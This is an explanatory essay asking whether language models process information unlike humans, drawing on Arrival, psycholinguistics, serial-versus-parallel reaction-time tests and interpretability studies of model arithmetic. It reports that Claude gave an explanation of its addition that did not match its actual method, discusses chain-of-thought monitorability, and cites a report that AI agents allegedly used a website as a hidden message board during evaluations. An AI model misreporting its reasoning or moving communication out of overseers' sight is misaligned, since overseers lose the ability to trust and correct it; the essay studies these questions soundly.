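# Whether the language of AI systems could reveal a mind unlike ours, and how to tell

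## What the question means and how language models produce text

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text that reads much like human writing. The computation that produces this text may still differ from human thinking in the order of its steps, its methods or its concepts. Any such difference may or may not show in the text. The question is about cognition, meaning information processing, and not about consciousness.

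The popular picture of a mind that reveals itself through its language comes from fiction. In Ted Chiang's novella *Story of Your Life* (1998), which Denis Villeneuve filmed as *Arrival* in 2016, seven-limbed aliens reach Earth and a linguist, Louise Banks, learns their two languages. Heptapod A is spoken, and Heptapod B is a script unrelated to it. Writers of Heptapod B join signs into one large figure, and a reader can start almost anywhere in it and follow the branches until they have read everything.

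Banks learns how heptapods compose sentences only when she asks to watch them write one. The sentence describes their planet, which has two moons of unequal size, an atmosphere mainly of nitrogen, argon and oxygen, and water over fifteen twenty-eighths of its surface. The first stroke forms part of the sign for oxygen, then the element that compares the two moons, and then the backbone of the sign for ocean. The writer had to know the layout of the whole sentence before drawing that stroke. Banks concludes that people experience events one after another while heptapods experience them all at once. As she becomes fluent, premises and conclusions begin to seem interchangeable to her.

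She could learn none of this from the finished sentence and needed the recording of the strokes. Heptapods also talk, which forces them to put one word after another, as humans do. *The linguistics of Arrival* (Coon, 2020), by the linguist whom the filmmakers consulted, describes what their speech still reveals about their minds. Heptapod A has free word order, even in conditionals, where human languages prefer to put the if-clause first. (Coon's example, "If it rains, I'll stay home", keeps that order in Japanese, although Japanese reverses the English placement of verbs and prepositions.) Heptapods also nest clauses inside clauses without difficulty. English speakers can follow "the cat that the dog chased fell", but they struggle with a second nested clause, as in "the cat that the dog that the mouse scared chased fell", and give up at a third. Linguists have attributed this difficulty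 to short-term memory, which must hold each subject until its verb arrives.

So when a radically different mind has to speak one word after another, the difference shows up only as loose word order and deeply nested clauses. Language models also produce words in sequence, and any difference is harder to detect in their writing than in the heptapods' speech, because the models learned their language from humans.

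### Pachocki's claim

Comparisons with aliens have since moved from fiction to real systems. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, opens with a 2023 passage by Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that it was as if a space alien had appeared who could talk to us "in an eerily human way". He asked what the nature of such an intelligence was, if it was not human. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published in September, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that machine intelligence comes from a "fundamentally different process" and is "not directly comparable to human intelligence".

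Pachocki's claim is narrower than the title. The different process he describes is training, in which developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of computing power, so that AI is "grown more than designed". He infers that nobody can assume the resulting system will hold to human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. His remark about comparability means that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people in enough abilities, even if it doesn't match them in all.

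Neither statement establishes the order in which a model reasons, or whether a reader could tell that order from its prose, and Pachocki offers no experiment on either point. A different origin makes a different mechanism more likely but doesn't prove it, since bats and birds evolved wings separately and both stay up by pushing air down. Researchers would still have to examine how the model works.

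### Four ways to differ

"Alien" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. A mind could differ from a human one in its methods, its concepts, the order of its steps, or its access to its own workings.

The heptapod case concerns the order in which a speaker thinks of the parts of a sentence. The earlier example, "If it rains, I'll stay home," could come from someone who thinks of rain and then works out what she will do, or from someone who has already decided to stay home and then looks for an excuse to put first. The words and their order are the same either way.

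Methods can differ while the order and the result stay the same. To multiply 25 by 16, one person might use long multiplication, while another multiplies 25 by 4 twice. Both write 400, so the answer alone doesn't show which method each person used.

The humans and heptapods in Chiang's story also differ in their basic physical concepts. Humans start from quantities such as velocity, which an object has at a given moment. The heptapods start from action, the difference between kinetic and potential energy added up over time, and find velocity hard to define. The human physicists eventually prove the two systems equivalent, so two minds can use different concepts to describe the world and still agree on every fact about it.

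Access concerns what a mind can report about itself. An English speaker immediately notices that the sentence with the cat, the dog, the mouse and the bird sounds wrong, but she cannot observe her short-term memory failing, so linguists had to propose that explanation from outside. A mind with better access could report the overload, while one with worse access might give a fluent but mistaken account of it. Human access is limited, which matters when judging a machine that misdescribes itself.

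These differences can occur separately. A system could reach its conclusion first and still use ordinary human concepts, or it could go through human-looking steps in the usual order without knowing it.

### How a model writes a sentence

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sentence "If it rains, I'll stay home." typically splits into nine tokens: "If", "it", "rains", the comma, "I", "'ll", "stay", "home" and the full stop. Suppose a person has typed the first six and the model has to continue.

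The program replaces each token with a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, an operation called attention, so that the list at "'ll" includes information about the earlier "if" and the rain. It then reworks the list at each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. After the last layer, the program converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

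A forward pass does not yield a word. It yields a spread of probabilities: say 0.6 for "stay", 0.1 for "be", and slivers for tens of thousands of others (the figures are invented). A small routine outside the network then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is sampling. If it draws "stay", the program appends the word to the text and runs the network again, now on seven tokens, to get "home", and once more to get the full stop. The model takes in its own words the same way it takes in the user's. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

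P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the routine had drawn "be" instead, the model would have continued from "be", perhaps with "late". Drawing a model's first token fixes only that token, unlike a heptapod's first stroke, which commits the heptapod to the whole sentence.

A language model produces text partly in parallel and partly in sequence. In the first forward pass, all six typed tokens go through each layer at the same time, and many multiplications happen at once within a layer. The layers run one after another, but their number is fixed. A model with 60 layers takes 60 steps to choose "stay", and it would take the same 60 if the next word depended on a hard calculation. The model generates new tokens one at a time, because the pass that produces "home" cannot begin until "stay" has been chosen.

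A transformer, the design behind most current language models, carries information from one pass to the next through the token it writes and through attention, which lets later positions consult activations computed at earlier ones. But information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one, such as from layer 60 to layer 1, only through a written token (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) contrasts the transformer with the older recurrent network, which passes its internal state forward from step to step. On its account, a transformer passes forward only the token, which holds just part of what the state contained. This slightly overstates the restriction, because later positions can also use earlier activations.

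*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats a forward pass as a circuit of fixed depth, and writing T tokens as T passes in sequence, with a single written token linking each pass to the next. When a 60-layer model writes "stay", "home" and a full stop, the longest possible chain of computation is 180 layers, linked by the tokens "stay" and "home".

The text a model writes before it answers, and then reads back as input, is its chain of thought. Simple inferences don't need one, but it helps with long calculations because the written steps add serial computation that the layers alone cannot supply. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that an idealised transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only a narrow class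 of problems that suit parallel computation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, attribute models' habit of reasoning in writing partly to their architecture.

Although a language model produces words from left to right, as a person must when putting thoughts into speech, its architecture does not settle whether it represents the ideas in that order. The activations at "If" could already carry information about staying home, and we can find out whether they do only by looking inside the network. Some newer designs also generate text differently. Models with recurrent depth run the same layers several times before each token, and diffusion language models draft a whole block of text and then revise all of it over several rounds.

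### What training does to each kind of text

Developers first train the network by pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If the author wrote "stay", the penalty is about 0.5 if the network had given that token a probability of 0.6, and about 4.6 if it had given it 0.01. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the network slightly to lower the penalty. The penalty depends only on this probability, so two networks that compute 0.6 in completely different ways get the same penalty.

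Later training controls the answers that users see more tightly than any other output. In the common method, as Pachocki describes it, a grader, usually another AI, checks the model's behaviour against a written specification or "constitution", and training rewards the model according to how well it complies. Answers therefore stay close to clear, considerate human prose, whatever internal processing produces them.

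Training constrains chains of thought less. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that end in a correct answer more likely, along with whatever reasoning text they contain. No one grades the wording of that text. Pachocki presents this as deliberate policy at OpenAI, which hid the chain of thought of its early reasoning model o1-preview from users mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it. When nobody grades the chain, the model has no direct incentive to conceal bad intentions in it, so people can monitor it. The same policy means that little besides habits from pretraining keeps the chain in good English.

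Messages between agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps, fall somewhere in between. Pachocki reports that reasoning increasingly blends with communication with people, tools and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so the supervision also affects the reasoning. He gives this as one reason OpenAI is less able to rely on the chain of thought, along with the models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning and their improving performance without written reasoning. Agents also send some messages through channels that developers neither planned nor set a style for. According to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents allegedly took over pages of a German programming website during evaluations and used them as a message board.

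Invented codes would be under the least pressure to look human. If developers reward two systems for solving a task together and never score whether a person can follow their messages, the systems can use any signal that works. *Ceiling of a Task* shows mathematically that a chain of thought can do indispensable serial work without being human-readable. Even so, systems that start from a pretrained model would probably build their first codes out of human words, because they already produce those tokens.

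### Why human-sounding text is weak evidence

Pretraining directly pulls all these outputs towards human form by penalising departures from what people wrote. This spoils the most natural test, which is to infer that something thinks like us because it talks like us. The inference is a good one for a human stranger, because nobody trained him to talk by correcting his sentences until they matched ours.

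How far evidence should shift belief between two hypotheses depends on how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose a pretrained model with human-like processing would write human-sounding text 99 times in 100, and one with thoroughly alien processing would do so 95 times in 100 because training forced it to. Seeing human-sounding text would then move even odds to about 1.04 to 1 in favor of human-like processing. These figures are again invented, but any two nearly equal probabilities would give a similar result. Fluent prose is therefore very weak evidence of human-like processing, and it is not evidence of alien processing either.

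There is a case for giving it more weight. The surest way to predict what people write might be to reproduce some of the thinking behind it, and Pachocki grants that these systems work through abstract concepts and can simulate facets of human behaviour. The argument is reasonable and probably partly true. But it is a reason to expect resemblance only where reproducing human thinking is the way to produce the text that takes the least computation, and a network with a fixed number of layers and massive parallelism will often find another way that takes less. The multiplication that ends in 400 is a simple example.

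The philosopher Matthew Brown looked into xenolinguistics, the small field that studies how extraterrestrials might communicate, for a workshop in 2024. He noticed that "there's no data", according to Scientific American's *How Might Aliens Communicate?* Language models provide more data than anyone could read, but nearly all of it is shaped by imitation. Elin McCready, another participant, complained that her colleagues assume everyone in the universe would use language for the same purposes as we do. Her warning also applies to language models. A chain of thought looks like an explanation addressed to a reader, but in the computation it serves to store intermediate results, which it can do while explaining very little.

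Strange text is somewhat better evidence of a mind unlike ours than fluent text is, because pretraining teaches models to write fluently and something must have overridden that. The cause may still be trivial, since wording that training doesn't grade can drift for reasons unrelated to how the model thinks.

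## Why a sequence of words does not prove a sequence of thoughts

People also speak one word at a time, but this does not prove that they think one word at a time. Early behaviourist psychologists proposed that each movement in a skilled sequence sets off the next. On this response-chaining account, saying "stay" produces sensations in the mouth and ear, and those sensations trigger "home". The American neuropsychologist Karl Lashley argued against this account in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951).

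*Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* explains one of his arguments, that the gap between two movements in typing or playing an instrument is often too short for feedback from the first to trigger the second. A typist working at 100 words a minute hits a key about every 120 milliseconds, but people need roughly 200 milliseconds to react even to a simple signal they are waiting for, so the second keystroke must be under way before feedback from the first can have any effect.

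Chaining also has trouble explaining what follows common words. "The" comes before thousands of different nouns, so saying "the" can't by itself determine which one comes next. Lashley proposed that several responses become active at once and that a separate plan, which he called a schema for action, puts them in order.

### Putting thoughts in a line

Speakers mostly cannot express two statements at once, so a speaker who knows many connected things has to choose an order for them. In *The speaker's linearization problem* (1981), the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt named this problem and treated the choice of order as a task in its own right, one that comes with any body of knowledge a speaker wants to put into words.

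People follow a few conventions in deciding what to say first. According to Levelt (1993), people asked to describe their apartment take the listener on an imaginary tour, either walking through the rooms or looking around. They tend to describe events in the order they happened.

People often describe things in a conventional order, which may differ from the order in which they thought of them. Someone describing a house may start with the hall, then the kitchen, then the bedroom, even if they thought of the bedroom first because its ceiling leaks. A witness to a car crash probably remembers the impact first but will still begin with the drive that led up to it. Giving premises before a conclusion is also a convention, and language models have read an enormous amount of text that follows it. A chain of thought with its steps in the usual order may therefore reflect that convention and be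 little evidence of how the model reached its conclusion.

### What slips of the tongue show

Speech errors can reveal when a speaker prepared a word, which fluent speech hides. Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, examined more than six hundred slips that she, her colleagues and her friends had noted over three years. One speaker meant to say "John dropped his cup of coffee" and said "cuff" for "cup". Another turned "week long race" into "reek long race". In most of the errors involving single sounds, as in these two, a sound came too early.

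When a speaker says "cuff of coffee" instead of "cup of coffee", the f most likely comes from "coffee", two words later. If he chose each word only after saying the one before, he would not yet have chosen "coffee" when he tried to say "cup", and its f could not have caused the error. So the sounds of "coffee" must already have been available. A single stray f could be a coincidence, but it is much harder to attribute an exchange to chance, as when "keep a tape" came out as "teep a cape", with the k exactly where the t should have been.

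Speakers also swap whole phrases by mistake. One meant to say "A fall in pitch occurs at the end of the sentence" but said "An end of the sentence occurs at the fall in pitch". The phrase meant for the end was ready early enough to come out first. Within one short sentence, this is a little like a heptapod drawing its first stroke with the rest already in mind.

When speakers swap words or sounds by mistake, other features of the phrase may stay in place or adjust to the swap. When "a current argument" became "an arrent curgument", the article changed to fit the new word, so the speaker must have settled on "a" or "an" after the sounds had swapped. When "a computer in our own laboratory" became "a laboratory in our own computer", the main stress stayed at the end of the phrase, on the second syllable of "computer". *Speech errors* includes a German example from Freud in which the speaker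 meant to say *dich* (you) and *meiner* (my) but said *mich* (me) and *deiner* (your). First and second person changed places, but each pronoun kept the grammatical case that its position required.

Fromkin used such cases to propose an order in which speakers plan what they say. Under this proposal, the speaker starts with a meaning, gives it a grammatical structure, and sets the melody of the phrase, including where the main stress will fall, before choosing any words. The sounds of the chosen words then go into a short-term store, where they can change places. The speaker adjusts articles and endings before sending commands to the muscles.

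Merrill Garrett observed in the 1970s that exchanged words usually come from different phrases and belong to the same part of speech, while exchanged sounds usually come from words close together. He inferred that speakers first assign words to grammatical roles and later lay out their sounds. In Gary Dell's 1986 computer model, units for the current and upcoming words are active at the same time, and a unit from a later word is occasionally selected too soon. *Speech errors* notes that researchers still disagreed about how many levels of planning there are and in what order they come.

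Listeners miss many slips and may hear the kinds they want to hear. Fromkin took precautions against this "desire" in herself, and a smaller set of slips that Boomer and Laver collected from tape recordings didn't differ sharply from hers. The look-ahead is also short. Sieb Nooteboom found that misplaced sounds in Dutch slips generally travel no more than seven syllables.

Slips of the tongue rule out a chain in which each spoken word triggers the next, but they leave open whether speakers prepare words one at a time or in parallel. The slip "cuff" for "cup" shows that "coffee" was ready early, but not that the speaker prepared "cup" and "coffee" at the same time. He could have prepared the words one after another, faster than he spoke, and kept the finished ones in a queue. Blends look more like parallel preparation. One of Fromkin's speakers, torn between "swinging" and "hip", called someone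 "a real swip chick", so both words were candidates for the same position. Even then, the speaker might have retrieved them one after the other.

### Two processes with the same reaction times

Psychologists have tried to settle that question by timing people. In a serial process each subtask starts only when the previous one ends, while in a parallel process they all start together but may finish at different times.

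In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorize a short list of items and decide whether a test item was on it. Their reaction times rose in a straight line with the length of the list, and he concluded that they checked the items one by one. Many researchers came to treat a rising line as proof of serial processing and a flat line as proof of parallel processing. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, objected that a rising line shows only that capacity is limited.

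Suppose a person has enough mental capacity to check one item in 100 milliseconds, and divides that capacity equally among all the items on a list. With four items, each check runs at a quarter of the speed, and all four finish together after 400 milliseconds. With three items, they finish after 300. The time rises in a straight line with the number of items, even though the person checks them all at once. A flat line is better evidence that the items are checked at once, because checking them one at a time could produce it only if each check sped up by just enough to offset the longer list.

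The resemblance can extend to every detail of the timing. For example, suppose a person responds when two parallel subtasks have both finished. Each subtask has an exponentially distributed duration with a mean of 100 milliseconds, so the chance that it is still running after t milliseconds is e^(−t/100).

Exponential durations are memoryless, so a subtask that has run for 80 milliseconds without finishing has the same distribution of remaining time as one that has just started. The blog Entropic Thoughts illustrates this with two customers whose service times are exponential. Each is equally likely to finish first, however long one of them has already been there.

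The average finishing time of the parallel process follows in two steps. The chance that both subtasks are still running at time t is

e^(−t/100) × e^(−t/100) = e^(−t/50)

so the first of them finishes after an exponential time with a mean of 50 milliseconds. The remaining subtask has been running all that while, but because it is memoryless it still needs another 100 milliseconds on average. The total is 150.

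Now take a serial process with a first stage that lasts 50 milliseconds on average and a second stage, starting when the first ends, that lasts 100. Both durations are again exponential. These are exactly the two waiting times in the parallel process, so the average is 150 here too, and the whole distribution matches. For either process, the chance of having finished by time t is

P(T ≤ t) = (1 − e^(−t/100))²

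An experimenter could record a million reaction times from each of two processes, one serial and one parallel, and get the same histogram. If the serial process picks at random which subtask to do first, the order in which the subtasks finish will match too.

In a related result from computer engineering, *P = FS* (2020) reports that a job spends the same mean time in a parallel array of queues as in the same number of queues placed one after another with faster servers.

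Townsend warns against reading too much into equivalences like these. A parallel machine made of "wires, gears or neurons" doesn't become serial because a serial formula describes how long it takes. The two machines still work differently, but the experiment has failed to detect the difference. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel systems "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment. Researchers also have to consider when the process stops, whether the subtasks affect each other, and how much capacity is available. They have often confused these properties with the serial or parallel arrangement.

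### Making each subtask easy or hard

Researchers can get further by changing the difficulty of each subtask separately and seeing how the reaction times combine. James Townsend and Georgie Nozawa developed a method of this kind in 1995. Suppose a person has to detect two dots of light, and the experimenter makes each dot either bright (easy) or dim (hard). That gives four conditions. From the mean reaction time (RT) in each, the experimenter computes an interaction contrast:

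RT(hard, hard) − RT(hard, easy) − RT(easy, hard) + RT(easy, easy)

The contrast measures whether making one dot hard adds more or less time when the other is hard than when the other is easy. If an easy subtask always takes 100 milliseconds and a hard one always takes 200, the results are as follows.

| Process | Easy, easy | Hard, easy | Easy, hard | Hard, hard | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
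| Serial, does both | 200 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Parallel, waits for both | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | −100 |
| Parallel, stops at the first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | +100 |

In the serial process the times add up, so each dim dot delays the response by 100 milliseconds, whether the other dot is bright or dim. A parallel process that waits for both dots takes as long as the slower detection, so once one dot is dim, dimming the other adds no delay. If a parallel process stops at the first detection, the response is delayed only when both dots are dim.

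Real durations vary from trial to trial, but the signs stay the same. Let a be the probability that the first subtask has finished by time t when it is easy, and a′ the same probability when it is hard. Let b and b′ be the corresponding probabilities for the second subtask. The mean duration of a process equals the area under the curve of the probability that it is still running at time t.

For the process that waits for both, that chance is 1 − ab when both subtasks are easy. The contrast is therefore the area under

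(1 − a′b′) − (1 − a′b) − (1 − ab′) + (1 − ab) = −(a − a′)(b − b′)

An easy subtask is at least as likely as a hard one to have finished by any given time, so neither bracket on the right is negative, and the contrast is negative. The process that stops at the first finish is still running only if neither subtask has finished, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The same calculation gives +(a − a′)(b − b′), so the contrast is positive. For the serial process, the mean times add, so the contrast is zero. It is also zero if a serial process stops after one subtask, as long as difficulty doesn't affect which subtask it does first.

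When durations are exponentially distributed with averages of 100 and 200 milliseconds, the contrast shrinks from 100 milliseconds to about 17 in either direction. An experiment needs many trials to detect an effect that small. This matters most for claims of serial processing, because they rest on finding no effect. Townsend notes that critics have questioned the statistical power of several studies that found none.

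The test's most important assumption is selective influence, which means that dimming one dot changes only the time needed to detect that dot. It also assumes that the two detection times are independent, that dimming a dot slows its detection, and that seeing the display and pressing the button take the same average time in all four conditions. Errors should be rare, or people may be trading accuracy for speed. A positive contrast can also arise when both dots feed one shared pool of evidence, which psychologists identify from the full distribution of response times.

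Selective influence, which here means making only one subtask harder, exposes the serial process that copied the parallel one. If the first subtask's mean time rises to 200 milliseconds, the first finish in the parallel process comes after 67 milliseconds on average instead of 50, and the rest takes another 167 instead of 100. To keep matching these times, the serial process would have to slow down in its first stage even on trials when that stage handles the easy subtask. This is mathematically possible, but it would be a strange way for a process to work.

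Other tests limit processing time. If an experimenter shows five items for 200 milliseconds, a serial process can spend only about 40 milliseconds on each, while a parallel process can spend the full 200 on all of them. Stopping a serial process partway should leave at most one item half done, whereas stopping a parallel one may leave several. The results Townsend reviews are mixed. In one series of pattern-matching experiments, people seemed to handle simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially.

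### The same behaviour and the same algorithm

Whether a machine thinks serially or in parallel is part of a broader question about what it would take for it to think as a person does. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two standards in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also runs the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

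Two sorting algorithms show the difference. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and moves each back to its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list into halves, sorts each half and combines them. Both always return the same sorted list, so they are weakly equivalent. But given eight items already in order, insertion sort makes 7 comparisons and merge sort makes 12. If the same items are in reverse order, insertion sort makes 28 comparisons and merge sort still makes 12.

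The sorted lists alone could never show which program produced them, but counting the comparisons would distinguish the programs after just a few lists. Pylyshyn therefore treated reaction times as evidence about algorithms, since they may show which inputs need more steps. Townsend's examples show that this evidence has limits, and a programmer could always disguise insertion sort by adding useless comparisons.

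Human-sounding text supports weak equivalence at most, and only for the kinds of input someone has checked. Strong equivalence also depends on what counts as a basic operation. A person and a program could both do long multiplication and carry the same digits at the same points, though no one expects a chip to match a brain neuron by neuron.

### Carrying the tests over to machines

A language model computes each new word from its earlier activations as well as from the words it has already written, so a plan could persist alongside the words and influence many of them. The model seems at first to fit the chain theory better than people do because each word it writes becomes part of its input.

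Slips are less useful as evidence about models than about people. In speech, saying a word too early in a sentence points to preparation. The same slip in a model's text might too, but it could also be a chance result of sampling.

Timing each token doesn't help much either. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so the time per token depends mostly on the hardware and how busy it is. The natural substitute is the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. Harder problems often lead to longer chains of thought, so token counts look a little like reaction times.

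Counting tokens can make a factorial test suggest serial processing even if a model works on two problems at once. Suppose a model has to solve two arithmetic problems and writes 30 tokens of working for an easy one and 50 for a hard one. The totals for the four combinations of easy and hard are 60, 80, 80 and 100, so the contrast is 100 − 80 − 80 + 60 = 0, as serial processing would predict. But the contrast is zero because the model writes tokens one after another, and the network may have worked on both problems during every pass. If the model writes only the answers, the hard problems may take no more tokens than the easy ones, and the test has nothing to measure.

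Training can also make a model wordy or brief without changing how it finds the answer, which is one reason to be careful when comparing token counts with human response times.

The number of rounds of computation is closer to a reaction time. A model with recurrent depth can run the same layers repeatedly until its answer stops changing, and a single round can advance two problems together. Suppose an easy problem needs 4 rounds and a hard one needs 8. If the model solves two problems in turn, it needs 8 rounds when both are easy, 12 when only the first or only the second is hard, and 16 when both are hard. The contrast is 16 − 12 − 12 + 8 = 0. If it works on both at once and stops when both are done, the totals are 4, 8, 8 and 8, and the contrast is 8 − 8 − 8 + 4 = −4.

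Counting rounds is also an imperfect test. Designers may fix the number of rounds in advance, in which case researchers have to reduce it and see which answers get worse, much as psychologists show a display for less time. Each round also passes through many layers, so a short serial calculation could take place within one round and look parallel from outside.

Psychologists have to assume selective influence because they can rarely change one mental subtask and leave everything else alone. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can test that assumption. They can run the same input twice, overwrite a chosen set of activations in the second run, and check whether the change affects only one subtask.

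Researchers can also stop a run halfway and look for partial results. In the worked example with identical reaction times, the parallel process would have done some work on both subtasks before finishing either, while the serial process would not have started the second. Inspecting the activations might reveal this difference, which timing could not.

Suppose a model writes a premise and then a conclusion that seems to follow from it. Researchers could alter the activations that represent the premise and see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have needed the premise to reach the conclusion. Researchers have used similar interventions to test whether a model plans a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it.

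Intervention removes only part of the limit. Researchers still have to work out which activations represent the premise. Changing those activations may have no visible effect, because the network stores the same information elsewhere or because other parts compensate. A large change can also push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works. And when a company offers a model only through a chat window, outside researchers can't intervene at all and have only the text and perhaps a token count.

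## What happens inside the model before a single word

Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it has their weights and can change their activations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used that access to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In a few cases, they traced the steps between the prompt and the next token well enough to compare them with the text the model wrote. Other researchers have since looked for similar steps in other models.

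### How circuit tracing works

Neurons, the individual units within each layer, are hard to interpret because most of them do many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately. It has 30 million units, called features, and is trained to use only a few at a time. As a result, a feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. The researchers label features by reading the passages that activate them.

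For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the possible next tokens. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram of these influences from the prompt to the output. The researchers remove the weak links and group related features by hand. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the companion paper on the method, demonstrates it on an 18-layer model.

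The graph describes the imitation, so it provides only hypotheses about how the real model works. To test one, the researchers suppress or add a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Circuit tracing misses a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter. They say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Where the transcoder fails to reproduce Claude's activations, the graph contains an "error node" that no one can interpret. The method also copies the attention pattern from the original run, so it can't explain why the model attended to one earlier word rather than another. When Claude names the opposite of "small", for example, an important step seems to work by redirecting attention,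 and the graph doesn't show it.

Some of the interventions are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees part of the predicted effect inside the network. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", it runs two calculations in parallel in one forward pass. One of them estimates the size of the sum: a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. These labels mark rough ranges, so they don't have to add up exactly.

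The other calculation uses only the last digits. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, the features for those digits activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The next closest numbers ending in 5, 85 and 105, are 7 and 13 away. A pupil who adds in columns has to carry a one because she adds the ones and the tens separately. Claude's rough estimate covers the whole sum, including what the last digits contribute, so Claude doesn't need to carry.

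Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features active, so the chat setting hadn't made the model switch to the method it described.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model it studied learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. The model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying digits. It learned to add through adjustments to the network that improved its predictions, and nothing required the resulting method to match the explanation. Someone reading the conversation would see a correct answer and a valid method, and would have no reason to doubt that the model had used that method.

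The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One passage cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year, 1995. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first, gives 1995, and the model uses its feature for 6 and 9 to get the final 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A reader would probably assume the model had remembered the date.

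### Rotation or many small rules

Researchers outside Anthropic have studied addition in models whose weights anyone can download. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each of these models has between six and eight billion weights. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles at once, a shape that they call a generalised helix. The activations for a number a are approximately a fixed mixture of

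a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the period of a circle, the number of steps to return to the same point. On the circle with period 2, all even numbers share one point and all odd numbers share another. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a point.

To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of the digit 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the two angles are 129.6 and 212.4. They add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

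To check that GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum while inserting activations, computed from the fitted helix, for a number from another sum. At best, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 86% as much as inserting the real activations did. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing all the activations for that number. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles. The helix also fitted Llama3.1-8B less well, so that model probably uses additional methods.

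Small errors matter more on a line than on a set of circles, though a line might seem simpler. The researchers fitted a very accurate line to GPT-J's internal representations of numbers and added by moving along it. This method got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models and two versions of Llama 3, but described their arithmetic differently. On their account, a model adds and subtracts with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of small rules, each carried out by particular neurons. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its rule, and together they favour 158.

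Researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to such a rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. This is good evidence that the model uses the rules, although the researchers chose the categories themselves and acknowledge that the way people tend to describe things may have influenced their choice.

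The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 could depend on the circle with period 10, and a rule about the range of the result could depend on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods. In both accounts, the model doesn't add in columns, and Claude's method of combining a rough size with an exact last digit resembles both.

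### What the wrong answers reveal

A pupil who forgets to carry writes 85 for 36 + 59. Her answer is 10 too low, and she makes this mistake only when the last digits add up to 10 or more.

Claude's method could also produce 85, if its estimate of the size fell below 90. But it could just as well produce 105, and either mistake could happen whether or not the last digits add up to 10 or more. Rotation would lead to similar errors. The numbers 85 and 95 share a point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the circle with period 100 and on the line. The number 94 is closer to 95 but lies at a different point on every circle, so the model is less likely to confuse those two.

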